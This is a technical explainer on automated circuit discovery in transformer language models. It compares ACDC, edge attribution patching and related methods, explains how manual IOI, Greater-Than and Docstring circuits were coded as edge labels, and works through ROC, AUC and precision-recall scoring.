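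The estimate is a linear approximation that applies the slope at the clean value all the way to the corrupted value. Attention weights and MLPs are not linear, so the slope can change considerably between the two values, and Syed and colleagues found edges for which the estimate was far too large.

EAP doesn't work with KL divergence as the metric because it gives every edge a score of 0. Before any patch, the divergence from the clean output is 0, its minimum, so the gradient that EAP uses is also zero. ACDC avoids this problem because it makes each patch and measures the resulting divergence. For EAP, Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference for IOI, which again require choosing a wrong answer for comparison.

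### Subnetwork Probing and HISP

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for circuits. These older methods choose nodes, and the candidate circuit consists of all the edges between the chosen nodes. They therefore include the edge between two heads in the circuit even if the heads have no useful connection.

Steven Cao and colleagues introduced Subnetwork Probing in 2021 to look for linguistic information in parts of a model. It gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1. In the adapted version, a component's output becomes

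mask × clean output + (1 − mask) × corrupted output.

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks at once, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective is to keep the KL divergence low while switching off as many components as possible, and a coefficient *λ* sets how much the second goal counts. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. A larger *λ* usually leaves a smaller circuit, but every value requires another training run. For the induction task, Conmy and colleagues tried 32 values from 0.01 to 250.

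Paul Michel and colleagues published the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) in 2019, as a way to decide which attention heads a model could do without. The adapted score for a component *C* is

the average over prompts of |(clean output of *C* − corrupted output of *C*) · gradient at the output of *C*|.

This is attribution patching on nodes, apart from the absolute value and a step that normalises the scores within each layer. The researcher keeps the *k* highest-scoring components.

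| Method | Selects | Setting varied | Computation on one batch of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching with a ranking | edges | *k* | one forward pass per edge, for all *k* |
| ACDC | edges | *τ* | up to one forward pass per edge, for each *τ* |
| EAP | edges | *k* | two forward passes and one backward pass, for all *k* |
| HISP | nodes | *k* | two forward passes and one backward pass, for all *k* |
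| Subnetwork Probing | nodes | *λ* | a training run, for each *λ* |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the compute it uses grows in proportion to the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of components. On the finer graph of GPT-2 Small with 50 prompts, testing every edge would take about 1.6 million prompt runs for a single threshold. EAP takes 100 forward runs and 50 backward runs for the same prompts, and a backward run uses about twice as much compute as a forward one.

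An ACDC run on IOI took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on one A100 GPU. That run used a fairly high threshold and the coarser graph, which doesn't separate queries, keys and values. Runs on the finer graph that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. They probably took longer partly because a program can drop a head's incoming edges without testing them once the head has lost all its outgoing edges, and fewer heads did so in these runs. Conmy and colleagues doubt that such large circuits matter much for discovery, but most of the points on their ROC curves came from these slow runs.

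### Negative heads

Wang and colleagues included the Negative Name Mover Heads in the manual IOI circuit even though these heads reduce the model's performance. A method that selects components that improve performance will tend to leave them out.

ACDC leaves out the Negative Name Movers when it uses logit difference instead of KL divergence, because it then removes any edge whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than *τ*. Suppose that removing an edge from head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, raises the difference from 3.5 to 4.0. The decrease is −0.5, which is below every positive threshold, so ACDC removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues found no Negative Name Movers at any threshold with this metric. This pruning can also produce a circuit that does much better on the task than the full model. Some small IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for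 the full model.

KL divergence counts a change in either direction, so it can detect negative heads, but only barely. At *τ* = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the manual circuit and none negative. The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 appeared at the lower threshold of *τ* = 0.00398, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads absent from the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. A researcher who did not already know about the negative heads would have had little reason to single them out.

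An obvious fix is to have ACDC match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising the subgraph's. Conmy and colleagues tried this with an early version of the algorithm and found it unstable. In one run, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When it is above the full model's value, removing a helpful head brings the two closer together, so ACDC discards a head it would have kept if the subgraph's value had been below. This makes the result depend even more on the order in which components are tested.

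EAP handles negative heads better because it ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores. When Syed and colleagues grouped the IOI scores by the type of head each edge came from, edges from Name Movers had mostly negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative heads had mostly positive scores. Both can rank highly by absolute value. ACDC therefore excludes negative heads more because its test for removal is one-sided than because it uses logit difference. However, the scores for edges from Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads were centred around zero, so EAP may rank many of these earlier parts of the circuit below the heads that write the answer.

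### Redundant inputs

OR gates, whose inputs can stand in for each other, are another systematic blind spot. The five-edge example above already showed ACDC keeping one of two such heads. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit they knew because they had built it. It has one layer, two attention heads and an MLP, and its residual stream is a single number. With *x* and *y* for the outputs of the two heads, the model computes

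1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. They used one prompt, on which both heads output 1, and replaced activations with zeros.

- ACDC found one of the two heads. It removed the one it tested first, and from then on the other was essential.
- HISP found neither. With both heads at 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat, so both gradients are zero. It also included the input node, which plays no part in the gate.
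- Subnetwork Probing found one head and several extra nodes. Conmy and colleagues could not explain all of these.

Ranking edges by exact patching would also have missed both heads, and EAP would have missed them for the same reason as HISP. ACDC does better here because it keeps one of the two heads, although which one it keeps is arbitrary.

The model is an idealised case, and Conmy and colleagues say that it has many easy fixes. They were more interested in which improvements would help on real language models, where clean OR gates may be less common than partial overlap. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small suggest that some overlap is normal. If so, a candidate circuit is more likely to miss true edges that had a substitute than those that did not.

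### Newer methods and exact patching

Most recent gradient methods try to repair the straight-line estimate without giving up its speed. EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the results. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used it to study how the 125-million-parameter model GPT-Neo reproduces passages from its training data. They moved the token embeddings from corrupted to clean in five equal steps:

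score(*u*→*v*) = [corrupted output(*u*) − clean output(*u*)] · average over *j* = 1, …, 5 of the gradient at input(*v*), with embeddings set to corrupted + (*j*/5) × (clean − corrupted).

This solves the problem with KL divergence. The slope is still zero at the last step, where the embeddings are clean, but it is generally nonzero at the other four. The estimate also depends less on the shape of the curve at one end.

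EAP-IG is still an approximation. Moving a single edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and averaging the slope over enough steps would match exact patching as closely as desired, but every edge would need its own series of runs. EAP-IG moves the embeddings instead, which changes every edge at once. It therefore needs only a few backward passes for the whole graph, but it measures each edge's slope in model states that differ from those in the patching experiment.

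EAP-GP, another variant, replaces the straight path between the two prompts with one built step by step from the model's gradients, to avoid stretches where the output barely responds and the slope is therefore uninformative. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. Their software library offers thirteen discovery methods, including ACDC, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default. The library also includes two methods that need only clean prompts, which helps when no natural corrupted prompt exists. IBCircuit learns masks much as Subnetwork Probing does, while CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

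Some researchers still use exact patching despite the extra computation. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close brackets in code. In a preliminary exploration, they found that edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, meaning circuits that reproduce enough of the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. They therefore patched attention heads exactly, and kept every MLP in the circuit to limit the computation.

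This is fairly weak evidence against the approximations, since Rai and colleagues give no figures for the circuits they rejected. They also patched heads instead of edges and did not have to choose among MLPs, so their final circuits faced an easier test. Exact patching did not always give small circuits either. They added heads in order of effect until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.9, counting the same head at different token positions separately. Counted this way, the circuit for closing three brackets in CodeLlama-7b had 5 heads, and the circuit for closing two in GPT-2 XL had 8,179.

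The size of a circuit chosen in this way depends heavily on how performance is measured. Lasy and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that preserved 85% of the model's performance. For the point at which the model starts to recite a memorised passage, they needed 141 edges when they measured the logit difference between the memorised token and the model's usual choice, but 3,769 from the same ranking when they measured the memorised token's logit alone. They say future work should check their circuits with direct activation patching.

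One compromise that reduces computation is to shortlist edges using gradients, then make the final selection using exact patching. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved on EAP alone in their test on the documentation task. If the shortlist has 1,000 edges, ACDC tests 1,000 instead of 32,923. But ACDC can't restore edges that EAP dropped, so the shortlist has to be generous, and even then it may lack both inputs to an OR gate.

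## Coding a manual circuit as labels for every edge

Most published manual circuits are diagrams in which arrows connect a few boxes, each containing several heads, with an explanation of what each box does. They rarely include a list of labelled edges. Conmy and colleagues turned the diagrams for IOI, Greater-Than (the task with the years) and Docstring (the Python documentation task) into lists of edges. To do so, they had to settle questions that the original researchers had left open.

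### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The positions below refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the word before is "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
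| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and pass on the same information |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | heads 0 and 7 in layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 in layer 10; heads 2 and 9 in layer 11 | last word | take over if the Name Movers are knocked out |

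To test whether the Name Movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representation of a name through a head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-Inhibition Heads, they patched in outputs from prompts that changed either which name repeats or where it first appears. Reversing the name information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99. These heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the repeated name's position.

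Wang and colleagues chose the circuit's eight Backup Name Movers using a cutoff they call arbitrary. After knocking out the Name Movers, they kept every otherwise unclassified head whose effect exceeded 2%. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have more diffuse attention patterns than the others in their classes. A yes-or-no coding gives all 26 heads the same status despite these differences.

When Wang and colleagues replaced all the heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They left every MLP running normally. They had found that the model could still do the task without any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. Some of the later MLPs must therefore matter to the task, but the study did not establish which.

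### From 26 heads to 1,041 edges

Conmy and colleagues converted an arrow from group A to group B into edges from each member of A to each member of B. For example, the arrow from the four S-Inhibition Heads to the three Name Movers becomes 4 × 3 = 12 edges. Every pairing is possible because all four S-Inhibition Heads are in earlier layers than all three Name Movers, and each pair gets one edge because the diagram shows the arrow entering the Name Movers' queries.

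Other ways of coding the same arrow give very different numbers of edges. Signals can also travel through the MLPs in layers 7, 8 and 9. Including those routes adds 10 edges from S-Inhibition Heads to MLPs, 3 between MLPs, and 7 from MLPs to the Name Movers' queries. A coder might also include keys and values, or link heads to later-layer heads in the same group (7.3 to 8.6, for example).

| Coding of the arrow | Edges |
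|---|---|
| Head to head, queries only | 12 |
| Head to head, queries only, plus routes through MLPs | 32 |
| Head to head, with queries, keys and values | 36 |
| Queries, keys and values, MLP routes and links within each group | 88 |

A method that returned exactly the 12 direct edges would find 100% of the circuit under the first coding and 14% under the last.

When Wang and colleagues patched a path from one head to another, they held the other heads fixed but recomputed the MLPs in between. An arrow in their diagram therefore covers the routes through MLPs as well as the direct connection. They didn't work out which of those routes the signal takes, so Conmy and colleagues included all the connections between the MLPs and the 26 heads, along with the MLPs' connections to the input and output.

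This decision accounts for most of the circuit's size. In Conmy and colleagues' version of the diagram, each arrow between groups of heads enters either the queries or both the keys and the values, which gives 124 edges. Another 13 run from the name-moving heads to the output. The order of the layers allows up to 690 edges between the 26 heads and the 12 MLPs, about two-thirds of the final 1,041. A method's true-positive rate on IOI may therefore depend more on how it treats MLPs than on whether it finds the connections between heads that Wang and colleagues studied.

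The group rule also goes beyond what the original experiments showed. Wang and colleagues patched each earlier head into the queries of all the Name Movers together, so a large effect shows only that head 8.6 influences the group. The rule labels the edges from 8.6 to 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as part of the circuit, even though the experiments didn't test them individually.

### The Greater-Than circuit

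Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the probability that GPT-2 Small gives to valid endings, minus the probability it gives to invalid ones:

probability difference = sum of *p*(*y*) over *y* > 32 − sum of *p*(*y*) over *y* ≤ 32,

where *y* is a two-digit ending. The average over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. A component that normally favours endings after 32 then favours endings after 01, so patching it raises the probability of wrong answers.

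Using path patching from the logits, Hanna and colleagues first found the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP can't read the starting year from an earlier position, so something else had to bring that information to the last position. They traced it to seven heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. These heads attend to the starting year's last two digits and raise the logit of that number. MLPs 9 and 10 then favour larger numbers, and MLP 11 favours roughly the 50 years after the starting year.

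This part of the circuit achieved a probability difference of 72.7% when everything else received corrupted input. They then traced the seven heads' keys and values back to MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, and the extended circuit reached 71.5%. They didn't trace the queries, which received clean input from the whole model when they tested the extended circuit.

That works for an experiment, but it is a problem when every edge needs a label, because taken literally it makes every connection into those queries part of the circuit. A head in layer *L* has 13*L* + 1 possible inputs to its query, so the seven heads would have 631 such edges in total. Conmy and colleagues noted that these edges would make up more than half of the circuit, and compromised by including only the ones from early MLPs. With four early MLPs and seven heads, this leaves 28 edges.

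They followed Hanna and colleagues' diagram, connecting the MLPs within a group to one another but not connecting the heads within a group to one another. This adds six edges among the four late MLPs. They also counted queries, keys and values wherever one group of heads feeds another. The resulting circuit has 262 edges.

Later users can inherit these choices through the software library auto_circuit, which includes a ready-made set of labels for the task. Its documentation page, *Greaterthan official*, describes the labels as based on the ACDC implementation. Two studies that score methods against these labels will agree on the compromise over queries because they share code, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the compromise was right.

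### The Docstring circuit

The third circuit comes from Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who studied a four-layer model without MLPs in 2023. The prompt is a Python function definition that lists several variable names, followed by documentation that describes some of them in order. After the entries for "state" and "size", the model should predict "shape", the next name in the definition.

Heimersheim and Janiak patched the model separately at each token position and found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy a variable name from the definition to the output. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 help them choose the right name. Both pass the preceding name forward within the definition, and 1.4 also retrieves the last name described in the documentation. When these two names match, heads 3.0 and 3.6 can attend to the name that follows. Heads 0.5 and 1.2 have supporting roles.

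They tested the circuit as a set of eight heads with all their connections. They also proposed which particular connections matter, but had no software for testing edges separately. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed these connections from the description. They left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which they considered irrelevant on these prompts, and arrived at 37 of the model's 1,377 edges. (One passage in their paper gives 39.)

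The 37 edges can be checked against the published code. The labels in auto_circuit's *Docstring official* list 24 connections, of which 22 run between heads or from the embedding to heads, and 2 run from heads to the output. Conmy and colleagues' graph also has a link from each query, key and value to its own head. The 24 connections use 13 of these inputs, so adding their links gives 37 edges. The graph's total of 1,377 edges includes 96 such links, and GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges include 432. The links don't reflect a choice about which components communicate, but they add to the edge count, so two researchers can report different sizes for the same circuit.

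The library also offers labels based on the heads that Heimersheim and Janiak tested, plus three that they added to improve performance. This version reproduces their experiment, while the edge-based version follows their explanation. It includes every edge that leaves one of the eleven heads or the embedding. Without the internal links, that comes to 588 of 1,281 edges, compared with 24 in the edge-based version.

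### Merging token positions

Wang and colleagues defined their nodes as pairs of a head and a token position. Their circuit contains 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of these pairs. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions, so they labeled an edge positive if it belongs to the circuit at any position in the prompt. An automated method therefore gets credit for finding an edge even if it finds that edge at the wrong position.

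In the Docstring circuit, the loss is clearest for head 1.4, which has one role in the definition and another in the documentation. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's output on the merged graph cannot distinguish the two. They merged positions because the prompts are long and separate edges for every token would have made the experiments much slower.

Separating the positions again takes some guesswork. In auto_circuit's Docstring code, comments mark one choice of position as "not entirely sure" and another as an inclusive guess, though Heimersheim looked over the positions briefly and found them reasonable. The edge from the embedding to the key of head 2.0 is in the circuit when positions are merged but has no position when they are separate. The comment beside it suggests that the token there, a comma, may not vary between prompts.

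### How well the coded circuits perform

Conmy and colleagues ran all three coded circuits the way ACDC runs a subgraph, with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit:

| Task | Edges in circuit | Edges in graph | Measure | Full model | Coded circuit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 32,923 | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 32,923 | probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
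| Docstring | 37 | 1,377 | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The IOI circuit keeps 79% of the logit difference in Conmy and colleagues' test, somewhat less than the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template and cut individual edges, whereas Wang and colleagues used all their templates and replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the IOI circuit is specified by its edges, but Wang and colleagues evaluated it by its nodes.

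Greater-Than comes closest to the full model, with a KL divergence of only 0.078, so the compromise over queries evidently did not ruin the circuit. Assuming natural logarithms, this divergence means that the full model gives its own predictions about 1.08 times as much probability as the coded circuit does, as a geometric mean. The factor is about 1.6 for IOI and 3 for Docstring.

The coded Docstring circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour well. Its logit difference is negative, which means that, on average, the highest-scoring wrong variable name scores above the right one. This is a demanding comparison, as even the full model's logit difference is only 0.48. But the eight heads with all their connections (464 edges) did better than the coded circuit, with a logit difference of −0.62 and a divergence of 0.83. Heimersheim and Janiak's explanation may be right about the main connections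 but omit many others that the model needs.

ACDC found a 98-edge circuit for the same task with a logit difference of 0.32 and a divergence of 0.67, both better than the reference circuit's. The reference circuit has 37 edges, so at least 61 of the edges ACDC found count as false positives. A researcher who reports only agreement with the labels would miss the improvement on the other two measures.

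### What to record when coding a new circuit

Every edge in the list needs a reason as well as a label, because a yes or a no can have several origins. These four examples come from the IOI circuit:

| Edge | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 → 9.9, query | yes | Wang and colleagues patched 8.6 into the queries of all the Name Movers together |
| MLP 8 → 9.9, query | yes | Conmy and colleagues added all connections between MLPs and circuit heads |
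| 8.6 → 9.9, key | no | Wang and colleagues did not study what affects the Name Movers' keys |
| 2.2 → 8.6, query | no | Wang and colleagues tested the S-Inhibition Heads' queries and found no significant effect |

An ROC curve counts the last two edges equally as negatives, although an experiment supports only one of those labels. Recording the reason for each label would let a later researcher drop the untested edges and see whether the score changes.

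The record should also state whether the graph separates queries, keys and values, whether it separates token positions, and whether the total includes the internal links. If the coder expanded groups by a rule, the record should include that rule and any exceptions, such as the one for Greater-Than.

The experimental conditions belong in the record because they affect what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test:

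- how finely the graph divides the model
- whether the researcher ablates nodes, edges or whole paths
- which ablation value is used
- which token positions are affected
- whether the patch destroys or restores the clean signal
- whether it applies to the circuit or to everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including those that identified the three circuits here, no two made all six choices the same way. The prompts and the output metric also need to be recorded.

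Finally, the coder should run the coded circuit under the same conditions as the discovery methods it will be used to score, and publish its performance next to the full model's. When a labeling decision could reasonably have gone the other way, as with the IOI circuit's MLPs, publishing both sets of labels is worthwhile because computing a second AUC from the same edge scores takes almost no extra work.

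## Computing the ROC curve and its area

Once every edge has a label, scoring a candidate circuit is a matter of counting. Let *P* be the number of edges in the reference circuit, whose edges count as correct, and *N* the number of all other edges in the graph. Two ratios describe any candidate:

true-positive rate (TPR) = reference edges in the candidate / *P*

false-positive rate (FPR) = other edges in the candidate / *N*.

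One ACDC run on Greater-Than kept 68 edges, all of them in the 262-edge manual circuit. Its TPR is 68/262, or 0.26. It kept none of the graph's 32,661 edges outside that circuit, so its FPR is 0.

On a plot with FPR on the x-axis and TPR on the y-axis, this run is a point on the left edge, about a quarter of the way up. A candidate identical to the reference circuit would be in the top left corner. The empty circuit is at the bottom left and the full model is at the top right. A random selection of edges falls near the diagonal between those two, because it includes about the same share of the reference edges as of the other edges.

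The ROC curve joins the points that a method produces as its threshold varies, and the AUC is the area under the curve.

### From a ranking to an area

Methods such as EAP score every edge, so they give a complete ranking. Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, gives a simple way to draw the ROC curve from such a ranking. The curve starts at (0, 0) and follows the ranking down from the highest score, moving up by 1/*P* for each reference edge and right by 1/*N* for each other edge. If several edges have the same score, a single diagonal line covers all of them.

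Suppose a graph has ten edges, and a method puts the four reference edges at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7.

| Edges kept | Edge just added | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reference | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | reference | 2/4 | 0 |
| 3 | other | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | reference | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 5 | other | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 6 | other | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 7 | reference | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 8 | other | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 9 | other | 4/4 | 5/6 |
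| 10 | other | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The curve moves right six times, at heights of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Each move adds a strip 1/6 wide, so the area is 5/6, or 0.833.

The height of each strip is the share of reference edges that rank above that particular other edge. The area averages these shares, so it equals the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge outranks a randomly chosen other edge. Counting pairs confirms this. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a reference edge and another edge. The reference edges at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all six others, the one at rank 4 outranks five, and the one at rank 7 outranks three. That makes 20 of 24 pairs, again 0.833. (A tied pair counts as half.)

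The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score does not change it, nor does replacing poor estimates of the effects with exact values that keep the same order.

### Joining separate candidate circuits

ACDC returns one set of edges for each threshold and does not rank the edges within it. A sweep over thresholds therefore produces only a few points on the ROC curve, and the researcher has to decide how to join them.

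Suppose that the only candidates available from the ten-edge ranking are the top 2, the top 5 and all 10. Their points are (0, 0.5), (0.333, 0.75) and (1, 1). There are two common ways to draw the curve between them:

- Pessimistic steps run horizontally from each point until they reach the FPR of the next, and only then go up. The area is 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.667.
- Straight lines join each point directly to the next. The area is 0.333 × 0.625 + 0.667 × 0.875 = 0.792.

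This is the same ranking that scored 0.833 when every cut was available. Joining the points by going up first and then across would give 0.917, so these three cuts show only that the area of the underlying ranking is between 0.667 and 0.917. Joining them with straight lines gives the midpoint, which is what the ranking would score on average if the edges between two cuts were in random order.

Conmy and colleagues use pessimistic steps, and only between points on the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate does at least as well on both rates and better on one. auto_circuit, the library with the ready-made labels, uses the same kind of steps. AutoCircuit's *Roc plot* describes its curve as pessimistic and draws each step horizontally, then vertically. A companion function, AutoCircuit's *Measure roc*, computes the points and adds (0, 0) and (1, 1) at the ends.

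Keeping only the frontier makes an erratic method look better than it is. If ACDC also returned a three-edge candidate with one reference edge and two others, its point would be (0.333, 0.25), well below the existing curve, so it would not affect the area. Conmy and colleagues plot such points separately, but a reader who sees only the AUC wouldn't know about them. These points matter because someone using ACDC on a new task has no labels to identify the bad thresholds and discard them.

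The steps have the opposite effect. They penalise a method for having few candidates, because adding a candidate can raise the stepped area but never lower it. This matters when comparing ACDC with EAP or HISP, because Syed and colleagues report EAP for every value of *k*, and Conmy and colleagues do the same for HISP. In the ten-edge example, using three cuts instead of all ten changes the score by 0.17, even though the ranking is the same. A fairer comparison would score every method at the same circuit sizes.

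Even then, the circuit sizes used affect the AUC. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict circuit edges. They compute their main AUC values from ten levels of sparsity, separately report the area over all score thresholds, and compare the two.

ACDC's candidates at different thresholds need not nest, so ranking each edge by the highest threshold at which ACDC kept it can produce a curve based on circuits that ACDC never returned. In the earlier five-edge example, this ranking would place the edges of both E→B→O and E→A→O in the candidate for *τ* = 0.04, although ACDC kept only E→A→O at that threshold.

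### Areas below 0.5

With a full ranking, an area below 0.5 means reference edges tend to rank below the others. For example, reversing the ten-edge ranking gives 4/24, or 0.167. An area below 0.5 can occur when a researcher sorts by signed effect, which puts the most helpful edges last. AutoCircuit avoids this by sorting by absolute value, as EAP does.

With pessimistic steps, an area below 0.5 can also come from having too few points. If a method supplies a single candidate with false-positive rate *f* and true-positive rate *t*, the areas are

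stepped area = (1 − *f*) × *t*

straight-line area = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2.

By itself, the 68-edge Greater-Than run would have a stepped area of 0.26 and a straight-line area of 0.63, even though it contains no wrong edges. A method that gives every edge the same score has only the two corner points, so its area is 0 with steps and 0.5 with straight lines. An area of 0.5 therefore doesn't represent guessing on a stepped curve, as it usually does. For example, three random candidates spaced evenly along the diagonal would have a stepped area of about 0.375.

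A similar effect probably influenced a published result. Conmy and colleagues obtained the 68-edge circuit by running ACDC with the probability difference as its metric. Their AUC for ACDC on Greater-Than with that metric is 0.461, yet the 68-edge circuit is far better than a random selection of edges. The low AUC suggests that other thresholds added few reference edges without also adding many wrong ones, and it is a poor measure of the small circuit that a researcher would inspect.

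### What class imbalance hides

Reference edges are a small minority of the graph, about 3.2% for IOI and 0.8% for Greater-Than. A false-positive rate that looks low can therefore stand for a large number of wrong edges. Precision, the share of a candidate's edges that belong to the reference circuit, makes this visible:

precision = TPR × *P* / (TPR × *P* + FPR × *N*).

Suppose a method reaches a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%, a point that looks excellent on an ROC plot.

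| Task | Reference edges | Other edges | Right edges in candidate | Wrong edges in candidate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 31,882 | 833 | 1,594 | 34% |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 32,661 | 210 | 1,633 | 11% |

About two in three edges in the candidate circuit are false positives on IOI, and almost nine in ten on Greater-Than. For precision to reach 50% at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to 2.6% on IOI and 0.64% on Greater-Than.

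Most of the ROC plot therefore describes circuits too large to be useful. A candidate no larger than the IOI circuit can include at most 1,041 wrong edges, which puts it in the leftmost 3.3% of the plot. For Greater-Than, the figure is 0.8%. The area under the rest of the curve depends on the order of edges added after the candidate has grown larger than the reference circuit.

Researchers who reconstruct gene networks, in which an edge means that one gene regulates another, face the same imbalance. *KINDLE* (2025) lists a dataset with 24,557 true edges among 2,727,452 possible ones, or 0.9%, and describes the AUC as overly optimistic in such cases. The imbalance doesn't bias the AUC, which is still the probability that a true edge outranks a false one, but a high AUC doesn't mean that most of the top-ranked edges are true.

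### Precision-recall curves, partial AUC and Youden's J

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR, which is called recall in this setting. Average precision summarises it in one number: take the precision at the rank of each reference edge, then average. In the ten-edge example this gives

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.830.

That is almost the same as the AUC, but the two respond very differently to extra wrong edges:

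| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ten edges | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Ten wrong edges in place of each wrong edge | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| 90 more wrong edges at the bottom | 0.990 | 0.830 |

In the second row, a researcher reading down the ranking finds ten times as many wrong edges, but the AUC doesn't change. In the third, the top of the ranking is unchanged, but the AUC rises to nearly 1. Dividing a graph more finely may add many edges that any method would rank last, which can raise the AUC even if the method is no better at finding the circuit.

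Precision-recall is preferable when someone will study the edges a method returns and needs to know how many are right. *The Distance Precision Matrix* (2016), another work on network reconstruction, recommends it for graphs with few true edges and reports both areas, as do Tan and colleagues. The drawback of precision-recall is that its chance level is roughly the share of reference edges, so an average precision of 0.3 is about ten times the chance level on IOI and almost forty times on Greater-Than. The AUC is easier to compare across tasks because its chance level doesn't depend on this share.

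Precision-recall points also need a different interpolation rule from ROC points, which can be joined with straight lines. Suppose the ranked edges are cut only after the top 2 and the top 10, giving a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.4 at a recall of 1. A straight line between these points gives a precision of 0.7 at a recall of 0.75. But if the eight edges between the cuts are in random order, reaching that recall means adding about four of them, one right and three wrong, so precision is 3/6, or 0.5. Straight lines would therefore overstate the performance of a method like ACDC when it produces only a few candidate circuits.

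Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. In the ten-edge ranking, the area up to an FPR of 1/3 is 0.208 out of a possible 0.333, or 0.625 after rescaling. Partial AUC suits comparisons where the researcher can say in advance how large a circuit is worth inspecting. For IOI, an FPR limit of 3.3% would cover every candidate up to the size of the reference circuit. The researcher has to fix the limit before looking at the results, because changing it can reverse the ranking of two methods whose curves cross. If ACDC has only one or two candidates below the limit, the partial area will depend mostly on how the researcher joins the points.

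Youden's J measures a single candidate:

*J* = TPR − FPR.

*J* is the height of the ROC point above the diagonal. In the ten-edge example, *J* is highest for the top four edges, at 0.75 − 0.167 = 0.583. Computing *J* doesn't require a curve, so there is no need to decide how to join the points, and it could suit a method that returns only one circuit.

But *J*, like the AUC, doesn't reflect the imbalance. On Greater-Than, an extra reference edge raises *J* by 1/262 and an extra wrong edge lowers it by only 1/32,661, so adding one reference edge along with 124 wrong ones still raises *J*. The candidate with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% has a *J* of 0.75, compared with 0.26 for the 68-edge run, even though it has about 1,633 wrong edges and the run has none. *J* makes sense when missing an edge is much worse than including an unnecessary one, for example when choosing a generous EAP shortlist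 for ACDC to prune. Precision and TPR reported together are more useful for a circuit that a person will interpret.

None of these measures determines which threshold to use on a task with no reference circuit. *The Distance Precision Matrix* raises the same problem for gene networks. Finding the threshold that maximises *J* on IOI requires the labels, and that threshold is not guaranteed to work on other tasks.

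### Scoring edges or nodes

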